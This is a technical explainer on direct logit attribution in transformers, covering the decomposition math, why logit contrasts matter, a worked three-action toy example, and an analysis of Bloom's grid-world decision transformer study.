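# Direct logit attribution, and why it needs a contrast

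## How direct logit attribution works

Direct logit attribution is a technique for finding out which parts of a transformer produced a given output. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's large language models and some game-playing systems. To pick one item from a list, such as the next word, a label or a move, a transformer first gives every item a score, called its *logit*. Direct logit attribution splits one item's logit into a sum, with one term for each part of the network. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Researchers often use it first because it requires only one run of the model.

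The arithmetic is simple, and it is exact under one convention about rescaling. Interpreting the result takes more care, because a part of the network may raise the chosen token's logit while raising every other token's logit by the same amount.

### From input to logits

Much of this work began on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. A lookup table called the *embedding* turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). The model adds to this another vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

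Every position in the text has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which passes through a stack of blocks (48 in the largest GPT-2). Each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector that a part of the network adds is its *write*, and any part that adds one, including the embedding at the start, is a *component*.

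An attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel and move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix, then adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, one for each *neuron*, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector of the original length.

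The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. A final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. The *unembedding* then compares the vector with a table that holds one *unembedding vector* for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The result, plus a constant in some models, is that token's logit. Last comes the *softmax*, which turns the logits into probabilities:

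p(a) = exp(logit(a)) / Σₖ exp(logit(k))

where the sum runs over all tokens k. The token with the highest logit gets the highest probability, and only the gaps between logits matter, because an equal addition to all of them cancels in the fraction. Nothing here depends on the outputs being words. A network that chooses among moves has one unembedding vector per move.

### Why the logit splits into a sum

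Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on the fact that the residual stream does no processing of its own. It is just the embedding plus everything that the layers have added since. The same holds inside an attention layer. The usual description stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but if one cuts that matrix into blocks, one per head, the product turns into a sum of separate head outputs. So the residual stream at the last position, after the last block, is

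x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where each cᵢ is the write of one component.

If the model took the dot product of x with an unembedding vector directly, the derivation would end here, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The final normalisation complicates matters. In GPT-2 it is LayerNorm, which subtracts from every entry the average of all the entries (centring), divides by a scale s that measures how widely the entries spread, multiplies each entry by its own learned factor (the gain g), and adds a learned bias vector b. Written out in full, the logit of output a is

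logit(a) = (g ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / s + b) · uₐ + βₐ

with ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, uₐ for the unembedding vector of a, and βₐ for the unembedding's own bias, if the model has one.

Most of this distributes over the sum. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we can centre each write separately. Elhage and colleagues note that centring is a fixed linear transformation that zeroes out one dimension of the space. Multiplication by the gain also distributes. The biases do not depend on x, and together they give each output a constant, b · uₐ + βₐ, which is the same for every prompt and belongs to no component.

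That leaves the division by s. It is the one awkward step, since s depends on all the writes at once. The standard convention is to *freeze the normalisation*: take the value of s from the run under study and treat it as a constant. Then

logit(a) = Σᵢ (g ⊙ cᵢ / s) · uₐ + (b · uₐ + βₐ)

where each cᵢ stands for the write after centring. The i-th term of the sum is the *raw contribution* of component i to output a. For the run that supplied s this is an identity and not an approximation: the contributions and the constant add up to the logit that the model computed. The identity does not tell us what the logit would have been with a different write, because s would then have been different as well.

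Many recent models use a simpler normalisation, RMSNorm, which skips the centring and takes s to be the root mean square of the entries. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) states the decomposition for this case as a formal proposition, and states it for the difference between two logits. It moves the gain over to the unembedding side, which changes nothing since (g ⊙ c) · u equals c · (g ⊙ u), and so obtains one fixed direction for a pair of labels y and y′:

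w = g ⊙ (u_y − u_y′)

Each component's share of the logit difference is w · cᵢ / s. Within one prompt, s is the same for every component, so it affects the size of the contributions but not their order. It varies between prompts, so a head that writes exactly the same vector in two prompts can get two different scores. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, mention this as a source of small variations in their measurements.

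In a model with no blocks, the embedding's term would be the only one, so the prediction could depend only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full-sized transformer still contains this term, and all the heads and MLP layers add their own terms to it.

### The procedure

In practice the method comes down to a few steps.

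1. Run the model once on the prompt. Store the write of every component at the last position, and the scale s of the final normalisation.
2. Choose an output a and look up its unembedding vector uₐ. To compare a with a rival r, use uₐ − uᵣ in its place.
3. Centre each write if the model's normalisation does so, multiply it by the gain, and divide it by s.
4. Take the dot product of each rescaled write with the vector from step 2.
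5. Add up the results, add the bias terms, and check the total against the logit (or logit difference) that the model itself produced.
6. Sort the contributions by size, and split the large ones further where that helps.

Step 5 takes almost no work and catches many mistakes, such as a missing component or a scale taken from the wrong position. For the largest GPT-2, the coarsest useful breakdown has 98 terms: the token embedding, the position embedding, 48 attention layers and 48 MLP layers. Splitting each attention layer into its 25 heads gives 1,250 terms, not counting a small constant vector that each attention layer adds to the output of its heads.

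Contributions can be negative, which means the component lowers the output's logit. They have the same units as logits, so a contribution of 1 to the difference between two outputs' logits multiplies the odds of the first output relative to the second by e, about 2.7.

### Splitting a head or an MLP layer

A head's write is itself a sum. If Aⱼ is the weight that the head gives to position j, and xⱼ is the residual stream at position j as the head receives it (after that layer's own normalisation), then the write is

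c = Σⱼ Aⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where W_V and W_O are the head's two matrices for picking up information and for writing it out. Put this into the formula for the raw contribution and it breaks into one number per source position. Chughtai and colleagues introduced this as an extension of direct logit attribution. Their prompts had the form "The Colosseum is in the country of", and a single head's contribution to "Italy" could come partly from the tokens that name the Colosseum and partly from the tokens that ask for a country. A total for the whole head would have hidden this. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) goes one step up again and adds the source positions together by span, so that each stretch of the prompt gets one score.

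By the time a late head reads the vector at position j, earlier heads may have moved information into it from other positions, so the vector may not represent only the word at j. Chughtai and colleagues warn that the split may mislead on long prompts for this reason. The formula also treats the weights Aⱼ as fixed. Elhage and colleagues call this freezing the attention pattern, and imagine one run that only records the weights and a second that uses them as constants. A position's contribution therefore contains no information about why the head gave that position so much weight.

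For an MLP layer the natural unit is the neuron. The layer's write is the sum, over all its neurons, of the neuron's activation zₙ times a fixed output vector vₙ, plus a bias. A neuron's raw contribution to output a is therefore

zₙ × (g ⊙ vₙ) · uₐ / s

with the same centring as before where the model uses it. Everything here except zₙ and s comes from the model's weights, so one can work out in advance which outputs a neuron favours, and the prompt only settles how strongly. The numbers get large. MLP layers typically have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, which gives the largest GPT-2 6,400 in each layer and 307,200 in all.

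Direct logit attribution can split a logit into contributions from individual neurons, but it cannot divide a neuron's contribution among that neuron's inputs, because the activation is a nonlinear function of them. Elhage and colleagues found MLP layers much harder to understand than attention for related reasons, and left them out of most of their analysis.

### What "direct" leaves out

A write can influence the logits in two ways. It stays in the residual stream until the unembedding acts on it, and it is also part of the input to every later layer, so it can affect what those layers write. Direct logit attribution measures only the first influence, called the *direct effect*.

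Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts this in one line. Let a now stand for the write of one attention head, let W_U be the matrix whose rows are the unembedding vectors, and leave the normalisation aside. Then

logits = W_U (a + R(a)) = W_U a + W_U R(a)

where R stands for the computation that follows the head. W_U a is the direct effect, and it gives the head's raw contributions to all outputs at once. Wendler labels W_U R(a) the indirect effect. Taken strictly, that second label is a little generous. For the equation to hold, R(a) must include everything else in the final stream, and some of that (the embedding, for a start) would be there whatever the head did. To isolate what the head caused, one would have to compare R(a) with what the rest of the model produces when the head adds nothing, and this requires a second run.

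Direct logit attribution can miss a component's effect entirely. For example, a head in an early block might add a marker meaning "a country comes next", in a direction whose dot product with every country's unembedding vector is zero. A late head picks up the marker and writes "Italy" because of it. The late head's raw contribution to "Italy" is large and the early head's is zero, even though the answer disappears without the early head. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes direct accounting as crediting each bit of logit "to the last component that wrote it". The method therefore tends to favour late components. This problem doesn't arise at the last MLP layer, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

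*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks three sources of error in direct logit attribution for early heads. Rescaling by the final normalisation is the mildest. Later attention heads are worse because they can amplify or cancel an early head's write, and after a cancellation the raw contribution may even have the wrong sign. Later MLP layers are the worst because a write may point towards the answer only after an MLP layer has transformed it, which a dot product with the original write can't detect.

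### Origins and tools

The method grew out of the *logit lens*, which nostalgebraist (2020) presented in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens takes GPT-2's residual stream after an intermediate block and applies the final unembedding to it, as if the model ended there. In general, early blocks gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later blocks gave better guesses, often close to the final answer well before the last block. Exceptions included a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", where the second "plasma" showed up only in the last few layers, although the model could have copied it from earlier in the passage.

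The logit lens decodes the running total at some depth, whereas direct logit attribution decodes a single addition to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the lens identifies where the answer becomes visible and direct logit attribution identifies which components wrote it. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained the largest GPT-2 on invented biographies, some of which contradicted each other, and used the lens to follow its uncertainty from layer to layer. Up to layer 40, the uncertainty fell as it did in a model trained on consistent biographies, but then it rose again. That places the conflict in the last eight blocks, but such a curve cannot single out a component within them.

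Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They argued that even where it seems to work, models may represent the same feature differently at different depths. This objection applies less to direct logit attribution, because whatever a component adds is still in the sum at the end, where the final unembedding is the correct decoder. But a component may write something meant for a later layer that happens to have a sizeable dot product with some unembedding vector. That dot product is a real part of the logit, but we learn little about the component from it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons clear old content out of the stream by writing its negative. The original write and its eraser can then both get large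 scores with opposite signs, which cancel out.

Direct logit attribution also draws on Elhage and colleagues' view of a transformer as a sum of separate paths from input to logits. They developed this view for attention-only models of at most two layers, covered normalisation in an appendix, and noted that most of the mathematics was not new. Chughtai and colleagues describe direct logit attribution as the logit lens extended to single components using this additive view.

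Researchers now seldom write the code from scratch. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library created by Neel Nanda, stores the activations of a run and does the arithmetic. Version 3.0, announced in April (TransformerLens, 2026), supports about 9,000 models. The central function, `logit_attrs`, takes a set of writes and a token. If it is also given an incorrect token, it subtracts that token's unembedding vector from the first token's before taking the dot products. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a listing of the source file, shows that the function uses the frozen scale from the original run. For the logit lens, the library recalculates the scale at each depth, so the difference between consecutive lens readings is not exactly the contribution of the layer between them. To save memory, the library can also reduce each neuron's output to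 a single score before multiplying by the activations.

The example in that file contains a mistake. It runs a small model on "Why did the chicken cross the" and collects contributions to " road" from ten components at all seven positions. It then finds the largest of the seventy numbers, but treats that number's index in the list of seventy as an index into the list of ten components, and so reports the fourth attention layer. The largest number actually comes from the embedding of "cross", which is not at the last position and so does not contribute directly to the prediction. This is why step 1 fixes the position first.

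Version 3.0 introduced another trap, because by default it leaves a model's weights as its makers published them. Older versions multiplied the gain into the unembedding vectors on loading, and code that relies on this will use the wrong direction unless the user turns this step back on. In May, *Add Direct Logit Attribution tool for TransformerBridge* (TravisHaa, 2026) proposed a single function for the whole procedure, which stops with an error if the step is off. It returns each component's contribution to the logit difference between a correct and a wrong token. It leaves out the unembedding bias, so the scores add up to the logit difference minus the difference between the two tokens' biases. It also rejects hybrid networks, such as those with Mamba layers, which do not fit the pattern of attention plus MLP. With either function, the user still has to choose which wrong token to compare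 against, a choice that the documentation of `logit_attrs` describes as "both important and difficult".

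## A worked example with three actions

Because of the softmax, the choice of comparison can change which component appears responsible for an output, and even whether a component appears to have helped or hurt it. We can see this by hand with three possible outputs and four components.

### What the softmax ignores

An equal addition C to every logit cancels in the softmax:

exp(logit(a) + C) / Σₖ exp(logit(k) + C) = exp(C) · exp(logit(a)) / (exp(C) · Σₖ exp(logit(k))) = p(a)

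*AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models select tools, proves the converse in a lemma, that two sets of logits can differ only by a constant if they give the same probabilities. Let S and S′ be the softmax denominators for logit and logit′. Equal probabilities mean that exp(logit′(a)) / S′ = exp(logit(a)) / S for every a, so logit′(a) = logit(a) + log(S′/S), and log(S′/S) does not depend on a.

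Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p(a) = logit(a) − log Σₖ exp(logit(k))

The last term is the same for every output, so it drops out of a difference:

log p(a) − log p(b) = logit(a) − logit(b)

Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, use the same steps to justify measuring logit differences in GPT-2. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* adds that training rewards a language model for the log-probability of the correct token, which can stay the same when a single logit rises. A logit difference avoids this problem because it equals a difference between log-probabilities, and it still splits into contributions.

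### The shared term

Let m be the average of all the unembedding vectors, and let c be one component's write after the final rescaling. Its raw contribution to output a splits into two parts:

c · uₐ = c · m + c · (uₐ − m)

The term c · m does not depend on the output a. The component adds this *shared term* equally to every logit, so it cannot affect the probabilities. Subtracting the contribution to a rival b cancels the shared term and leaves c · (uₐ − u_b). Apart from biases, the shared terms of all components add up to the average logit, since the average of the dot products is the dot product with the average vector.

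The size of the shared term is arbitrary. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) subtracted a multiple of m from every unembedding vector in small language models before rounding the vectors to four bits per number. This subtraction changes the rounding errors but leaves the unrounded model's probabilities exactly the same. For Phi-4-mini, the best multiple in their search was 4, which turns the average vector from m into −3m, so every shared term changes sign and triples in size. Raw contributions computed before and after the subtraction would therefore be very different, even though the model's predictions had not changed.

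In trained models the average vector can be far from zero. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reports that it grew large at high learning rates in language models of 16 million to 221 million parameters. Earlier work cited in the paper attributes the drift to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. In the runs prone to instability, the final residual stream also tended to line up with the average vector, which makes the shared terms even larger. Two common remedies for oversized logits instead kept the average logit negative, so even the sign of the shared term may depend on the training method.

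### Four components and three actions

Take a toy network that steers an agent on a grid and chooses between going forward, right and left. Its residual stream has three entries. The numbers are invented, the final normalisation has already been applied, and there are no biases. The unembedding vectors are

- forward: (4, 1, 0)
- right: (4, 0, 1)
- left: (4, −1, −1)

and their average is m = (4, 0, 0). Four components write to the residual stream: the embedding, two attention heads and an MLP layer. Adding up their writes gives x = (3.6, 1.3, 1.1). The logit of forward is 3.6 × 4 + 1.3 × 1 + 1.1 × 0 = 15.7, and the same sum gives 15.5 for right and 12.0 for left. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.54, 0.44 and 0.01. The network goes forward, but only just.

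| Component | Write | To forward | To right | To left | Shared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Head A | (0.1, 1.5, 0) | 1.9 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Head B | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MLP | (3, 0.1, 0.4) | 12.1 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Total | (3.6, 1.3, 1.1) | 15.7 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 14.4 |

The MLP contributes more to right than to forward, and 12.0 of the 12.1 it contributes to forward is the shared term. Someone who looked only at the contributions to forward would miss this and conclude that the MLP explains 77% of the decision (12.1 out of 15.7) and head A 12%.

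Removing individual writes confirms this. Removing the MLP's write, with the other writes and the scale unchanged, gives logits of 3.6, 3.1 and 0.5. Forward is still the most likely action, and its probability rises from 0.54 to 0.61. Removing head A's write instead gives logits of 13.8, 15.1 and 13.1. Right becomes the most likely action, with a probability of 0.71, and forward drops to 0.19.

Kadav and colleagues' trick also works here. Subtracting 4m from each unembedding vector changes forward's vector to (−12, 1, 0) and lowers the MLP's raw contribution from 12.1 to −35.9, but the three probabilities stay the same.

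*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which passes credit for a single logit backwards through a network, acknowledges a related weakness: because the method stops before the softmax, it misses components that suppress the answer. In the toy network, the MLP's effect against forward is visible only in what it adds to the logit for right.

The shared term does matter a little in models that use *soft-capping*, such as Gemma 2. These models replace each logit l with 30 · tanh(l/30), which squeezes large values, before applying the softmax. A constant added to every logit before capping therefore no longer cancels. With this cap, the toy network's gap of 0.2 between forward and right would shrink to 0.15, whereas without the shared 14.4 it would stay at 0.20. Capping doesn't change the order of the outputs. For these models, the algebra above applies to the logits before capping, and the step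 to probabilities has to be corrected for the cap.

### Choosing the rival

Once the shared term is gone, the result depends on what we compare forward with. The table gives the contributions under four contrasts, and the next subsection covers the last one.

| Component | Against right | Against left | Mean-centred | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
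| Head B | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| MLP | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.13 |
| Total | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.14 |

Right is the *runner-up*, the output with the second-highest logit, so the *runner-up contrast* uses the direction u_forward − u_right = (0, 1, −1). Head A contributes 1.5 along this direction, head B and the MLP together contribute −1.3, and the embedding contributes 0. Exponentiating each contribution gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds of forward over right. The factor is e^1.5, or about 4.5, for head A, 0.37 for head B, and 0.74 for the MLP. Their product is about 1.22, the ratio of forward's probability (0.54) to right's (0.44). Doubling head A's write would square its factor, to about 20.

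The MLP's contribution to forward is −0.3 when measured against right but +0.6 when measured against left, because the MLP adds more to the logit for right than to the logit for forward, and least to the logit for left. Whether the MLP helped forward therefore depends on which action forward is compared with.

The runner-up is the natural contrast if the question is why the network chose this action over the one it came closest to choosing. But the runner-up can change from one prompt to the next, and it may not be the alternative a researcher cares about. People studying GPT-2 often ask why the model completes a sentence with one name, "Mary", when another, "John", also appears in it. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, favours comparing the two names because this controls for everything they have in common, such as the fact that the next word should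 be a name. However, the comparison doesn't explain why the model preferred a name to a word like "the", which may well be the actual runner-up.

One way to avoid picking a rival is to compare with all outputs at once. The *mean-centred logit* is an output's logit minus the average logit. For forward, this is 15.7 − 14.4 = 1.3, and the matching direction is uₐ − m. Outsiders can compute it without seeing the logits. Companies that sell access to a language model often reveal log-probabilities but not logits, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that centring the log-probabilities gives the same result as centring the logits. In the toy network the log-probabilities are −0.61, −0.81 and −4.31. Their average is −1.91, and forward is again 1.3 above it.

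The plain average counts left, which the network almost never chooses, as heavily as right. The embedding raises forward and right by the same amount and left by less, so it gets a mean-centred score of 0.2 even though it does not affect the choice between forward and right. Mean-centring removes only what *all* outputs share, so anything shared by just the leading outputs still counts towards the score. This matters more with a large vocabulary. In GPT-2's, nearly all of the weight in the average falls on tokens that would make no sense in the sentence, so a component that raises every plausible token by the same amount can get a high score without affecting which of them ranks highest.

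*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) computes component scores with mean-centred unembedding vectors, and says in a footnote that the centring makes a score measure how much a component raises the target's probability. This does not always hold. The toy MLP has a mean-centred score of +0.1, yet removing it raises forward's probability.

### Weighing every rival by its probability

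A contrast that does track probability, at least for small changes, follows from the formula for log p(a). Suppose one adds a small multiple η of a component's write c to the residual stream. Each logit k then changes by η c · uₖ, and differentiating log p(a) with respect to η at zero gives

c · uₐ − Σₖ p(k) c · uₖ = c · (uₐ − Σₖ p(k) uₖ)

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) proves the general version of this for any change to the logits. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) states it for a network that chooses actions. The derivative of log p(a) is 1 − p(a) with respect to a's logit and −p(k) with respect to any other logit k. The *log-probability direction* is the vector in brackets, the unembedding vector of a minus the probability-weighted average of all the unembedding vectors. The mean-centred direction differs only in giving every vector equal weight,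 so the two are the same when all outputs are equally likely.

In the toy network, the weighted average is about (4, 0.53, 0.43), so the direction is (0, 0.47, −0.43). The MLP's score is 0.1 × 0.47 − 0.4 × 0.43 = −0.13, which has the correct sign. The embedding's score is 0.01.

Since the probabilities add up to one, the direction also equals Σₖ p(k)(uₐ − uₖ), the sum of the contrasts with every rival, each weighted by that rival's probability. Right has a weight of 0.44 and left 0.013, so head A gets 0.44 × 1.5 + 0.013 × 3.0 ≈ 0.71. When one rival holds nearly all of the remaining probability, as right does here, the result is close to a scaled-down runner-up contrast. When the remaining probability is spread over many tokens, the log-probability direction includes all of them, while the runner-up contrast includes only one.

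An experiment by Kadav and colleagues supports weighting by probability. On Phi-4-mini, under one of their rounding methods, the shifted vectors gave a larger total error in the logits than the original vectors, even excluding any error common to all tokens. But the rounded model's predictions came closer to the original model's. The extra error was on tokens with probabilities below one in a million, and the error on likely tokens fell. Tokens with a probability of at least 1% accounted for 72% of the improvement on the experiment's probability-weighted measure of error.

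The weights on the rivals add up to 1 − p(a), so every score shrinks as the model becomes more certain. When p(a) is 0.999, the scores are a thousandth of the weighted average of the contrasts. This doesn't change the ranking of components within a prompt, but it makes scores hard to compare between prompts where the model is confident and prompts where it isn't. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) addresses the same problem in tracing predictions back to training documents. It considers using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because their gradient does not vanish as p approaches one. For component scores, using the log-odds is equivalent to dividing by 1 − p(a). In the toy network, the scores become 0.02, 1.54, −0.99 and −0.27, which are very close to those from the runner-up contrast.

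These scores sum to logit(a) minus the probability-weighted average logit, not to log p(a). The sum also equals log p(a) minus the probability-weighted average log-probability. For forward, that is −0.61 + 0.75 = 0.14.

They are also only a local approximation. The probabilities serve as weights, and a large write changes the probabilities. Head A's score is 0.71, but removing its write lowers log p(forward) by 1.03, from −0.61 to −1.64. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives an exact formula for such finite changes. It replaces each probability with the *logarithmic mean* of its values before and after,

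ℓₖ = (p₁(k) − p₀(k)) / (log p₁(k) − log p₀(k))

and divides by the sum of all the ℓₖ so that the weights again add up to one. With head A absent in the "before" state and present in the "after" state, the weights are about 0.36 for forward, 0.60 for right and 0.04 for left. The weighted average of the head's raw contributions is then 0.87, and 1.9 − 0.87 = 1.03, as it should be. The drawback is that the weights depend on the pair of states. If one removes the components one at a time, each has its own weights, and the four effects no longer form a breakdown of a single total.

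### Percentages of a small difference

Contributions expressed as percentages of the total are hard to interpret when the total is small. The percentages for raw contributions, such as the MLP's 77%, look well behaved largely because the shared term inflates the total, making up 14.4 of forward's 15.7. When forward is contrasted with right, the total is only 0.2, so head A accounts for 750% of the difference, head B for −500% and the MLP for −150%, which still add up to 100%.

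These shares are also unstable. If head B's contribution were −1.1 instead of −1.0, the total would halve to 0.1 and head A's share would jump to 1,500%. At −1.3, the total would be −0.1 and head A's share −1,500%. In both cases, head A still pushes towards forward by the same amount as before. The contributions change smoothly, but the shares divide them by a total that cancellation has brought close to zero. The runner-up contrast is the most prone to this problem because the runner-up is by definition the rival with the smallest gap.

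Averaging over prompts makes this worse. Suppose head A contributes 1.5 on each of two prompts, and the total differences are 0.2 and 4.0. Its shares are 750% and 37.5%, which average 394%, almost all of it from the near-tie. Summing the contributions and the differences before dividing gives 3.0 out of 4.2, or 71%.

Another option is to divide by the sum of the absolute contributions, here 2.8. Head A then has 54%, head B 36% and the MLP 11%, but the signs have to be reported separately and the shares no longer show the size of the final gap. Chen and colleagues, whose method repeatedly divides a component's credit among its inputs, set a minimum size for the denominator so that near-cancellation cannot magnify the credit without limit. As a result, the credit they distribute no longer adds up exactly to the original amount. For a single decision, it is simplest to report the contributions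 in logits with their total: +1.5, −1.0, −0.3 and 0, for a gap of 0.2.

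## A grid-world agent choosing where to move

Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to steer an agent around a grid using the same three actions as the toy network (go forward, turn right and turn left). Bloom then used direct logit attribution to work out which components made the agent take each action.

### The task and the network

A decision transformer predicts actions much as a language model predicts words. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design. The network trains on recorded games in which each step is labeled with the reward still to come, and it learns to predict the recorded action from that label and the past states and actions. After training, a user can set the label to any target reward, and the network should play well when the target is high and badly when it is low.

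In the task Bloom chose, described in the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the agent has to cross an empty room to a green goal square without hitting moving obstacles. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). Hitting an obstacle brings a penalty of 1 and ends the game, and in Bloom's account so does walking into a wall. Running out of time earns nothing.

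The training games came from another agent that was learning the task by trial and error, so they included both good and bad play. Bloom tried several network sizes and settled on one with a single attention layer of two heads, one MLP layer and a residual stream of 128 entries. Its input is one token for the target reward and one for the current state. The action logits come from the residual stream at the state token, and the target reward can reach that position only through the two heads.

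Bloom also removed all normalisation from the network, which reduces the decomposition to

logit(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ · uₐ + βₐ

There is no scale s left to freeze, so when a component's write changes, its direct contribution changes by exactly the dot product of that change with uₐ. Contributions from different states are also on the same scale. The components still affect each other, because the MLP's input includes what the heads have written.

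With a target of 0.9, the trained agent avoided walls and obstacles and entered the goal. With a target of 0, it avoided the goal as well and usually survived until time ran out. With a target of −1, it avoided the goal and walls but no longer avoided obstacles, although walking into a wall would have achieved the target just as well.

### Forward against right

Bloom subtracts one action's unembedding vector from another's and calls the result a *preference direction*. Bloom uses this contrast because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Most of the study uses u_forward − u_right, so a positive score favours going forward over turning right.

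The embedding of the target reward is a fixed vector multiplied by the target. Its dot product with the forward-right direction is about +1.13 per unit of reward, which gives about +1.0 at a target of 0.9 and −1.13 at a target of −1. Bloom notes that the embedding would contribute to the action only if a head moved it to the position that produces the logits. The head would also multiply it by its own matrices, so its contribution could differ from these values in size or even in sign.

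The state embedding does contribute directly. The agent sees a window of 7 by 7 squares, and three numbers describe each square: one for the type of object, one for its colour and one for whether a door is open, which is irrelevant here. For the square directly ahead, the object number has a weight of 0.27 along the forward-right direction and the colour number has a weight of −0.742. A wall has object number 2 and colour number 5, so it contributes

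2 × 0.27 + 5 × (−0.742) = 0.54 − 3.71 = −3.17

The same sum for the other kinds of square gives the following.

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Forward against right | Right move at target 0.9 | Right move at target −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | Forward is safe | Forward is safe |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 | Turn | Forward would do |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.136 | Turn | Forward |
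| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 | Forward | Turn |

A wall ahead multiplies the odds of forward over right by e^−3.17, or about 0.04, and a goal multiplies them by about 4. The agent needs both effects when the target is 0.9. The obstacle's score, however, slightly favours walking into the obstacle and is only 0.13 lower than the score for an empty square. The scores also don't depend on the target, so the goal still gets +1.42 when the target is −1 and the agent should turn away. Other components have to correct for both problems.

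Bloom blames the encoding, which treats categories as quantities, so that an obstacle (6) counts as three quarters of a goal (8). Early versions of the agent avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, until Bloom showed them the final steps of games more often during training. But obstacles could have had a negative score even with this encoding. With an object weight of 0.27, any colour weight between −0.81 and −2.16 would have achieved this while keeping the goal's score positive. The trained weight of −0.742 is just outside that range. Bloom later told a reader that a better encoding gave mostly similar results. The square ahead is also only one of 49 in the agent's view, and Bloom found weights for other squares that were large enough to matter.

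### What ablation confirmed and added

Bloom next replaced each component's write with that write's average, one component at a time, and ran the network again. Setting the write to zero instead gave similar results. In each of the situations below, the intact network assigned the forward action a probability of about 0.

| Ablated component | Situation | Probability of forward afterwards | Behaviour lost |
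|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Target −1, goal ahead, coming from the top | 0.48 | Avoiding the goal |
| Head 1 | Target 0.9, obstacle ahead | 0.90 | Avoiding obstacles |
| MLP | Target −1, goal ahead, coming from the left | 0.88 | Avoiding the goal |

The ablation results matched the attribution for both heads. Each head contributed negatively along the forward-right direction, and ablating either one let the agent go forward. Ablating either head also shrank the MLP's contribution against forward, which attribution could not have shown. The MLP had been amplifying the heads, so each head mattered more than its direct effect suggests. Bloom's evidence that the state embedding detects walls comes from attribution alone, because the ablations covered only the heads and the MLP.

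Bloom also proposed a mechanism for head 1. The head divides its attention between the target-reward token and the state token, and an object directly ahead shifts attention towards the state token. Through this head, the object number of the square ahead has a weight of −0.864 on the logit for forward, and the colour number has a weight of 0.168. Before multiplying by the attention weight, an obstacle therefore adds −0.864 × 6 + 0.168 × 2 = −4.85 to that logit, compared with −0.86 for an empty square. The shift in attention also reduces how much the target-reward token adds to the logit for forward.

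This part of the analysis drops the contrast and uses the logit for forward alone. The ablation shows the head matters, but it doesn't show how much of the −4.85 is shared with the other actions. The mechanism can't be complete, because the same weights give −6.74 for a goal square, which the agent does enter at a target of 0.9.

Bloom describes the study as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. The analysis relied on playing the game in an interactive app and watching the contributions change, so it could easily have missed counterexamples. Bloom also tuned the training to make the network as interpretable as possible, and considers the result only weak evidence that the same methods would work on more complicated decision transformers.

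### The action left out

With three actions, comparing any two leaves one out. Bloom acknowledges this but found that the logits for left and right correlate strongly, so comparing forward with either should give similar results. That is a reasonable defence for studying whether the agent goes forward or turns, but not for studying which way it turns.

After the ablation of head 0, the probabilities were 0.48 for forward, 0.28 for left and 0.24 for right, so the runner-up was left, not right. The logit for forward was 0.54 above the logit for left and 0.69 above the logit for right, so it matters little which difference one reports. Before the ablation, forward had a probability of about 0, and the agent was choosing between left and right. The forward-right direction can explain why the agent did not go forward, but not which turn it preferred. Bloom also noticed that the agent tended to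 move clockwise around the grid, and suggested that it had picked this up from successful training games. Finding the components behind this tendency would require the right-left direction.

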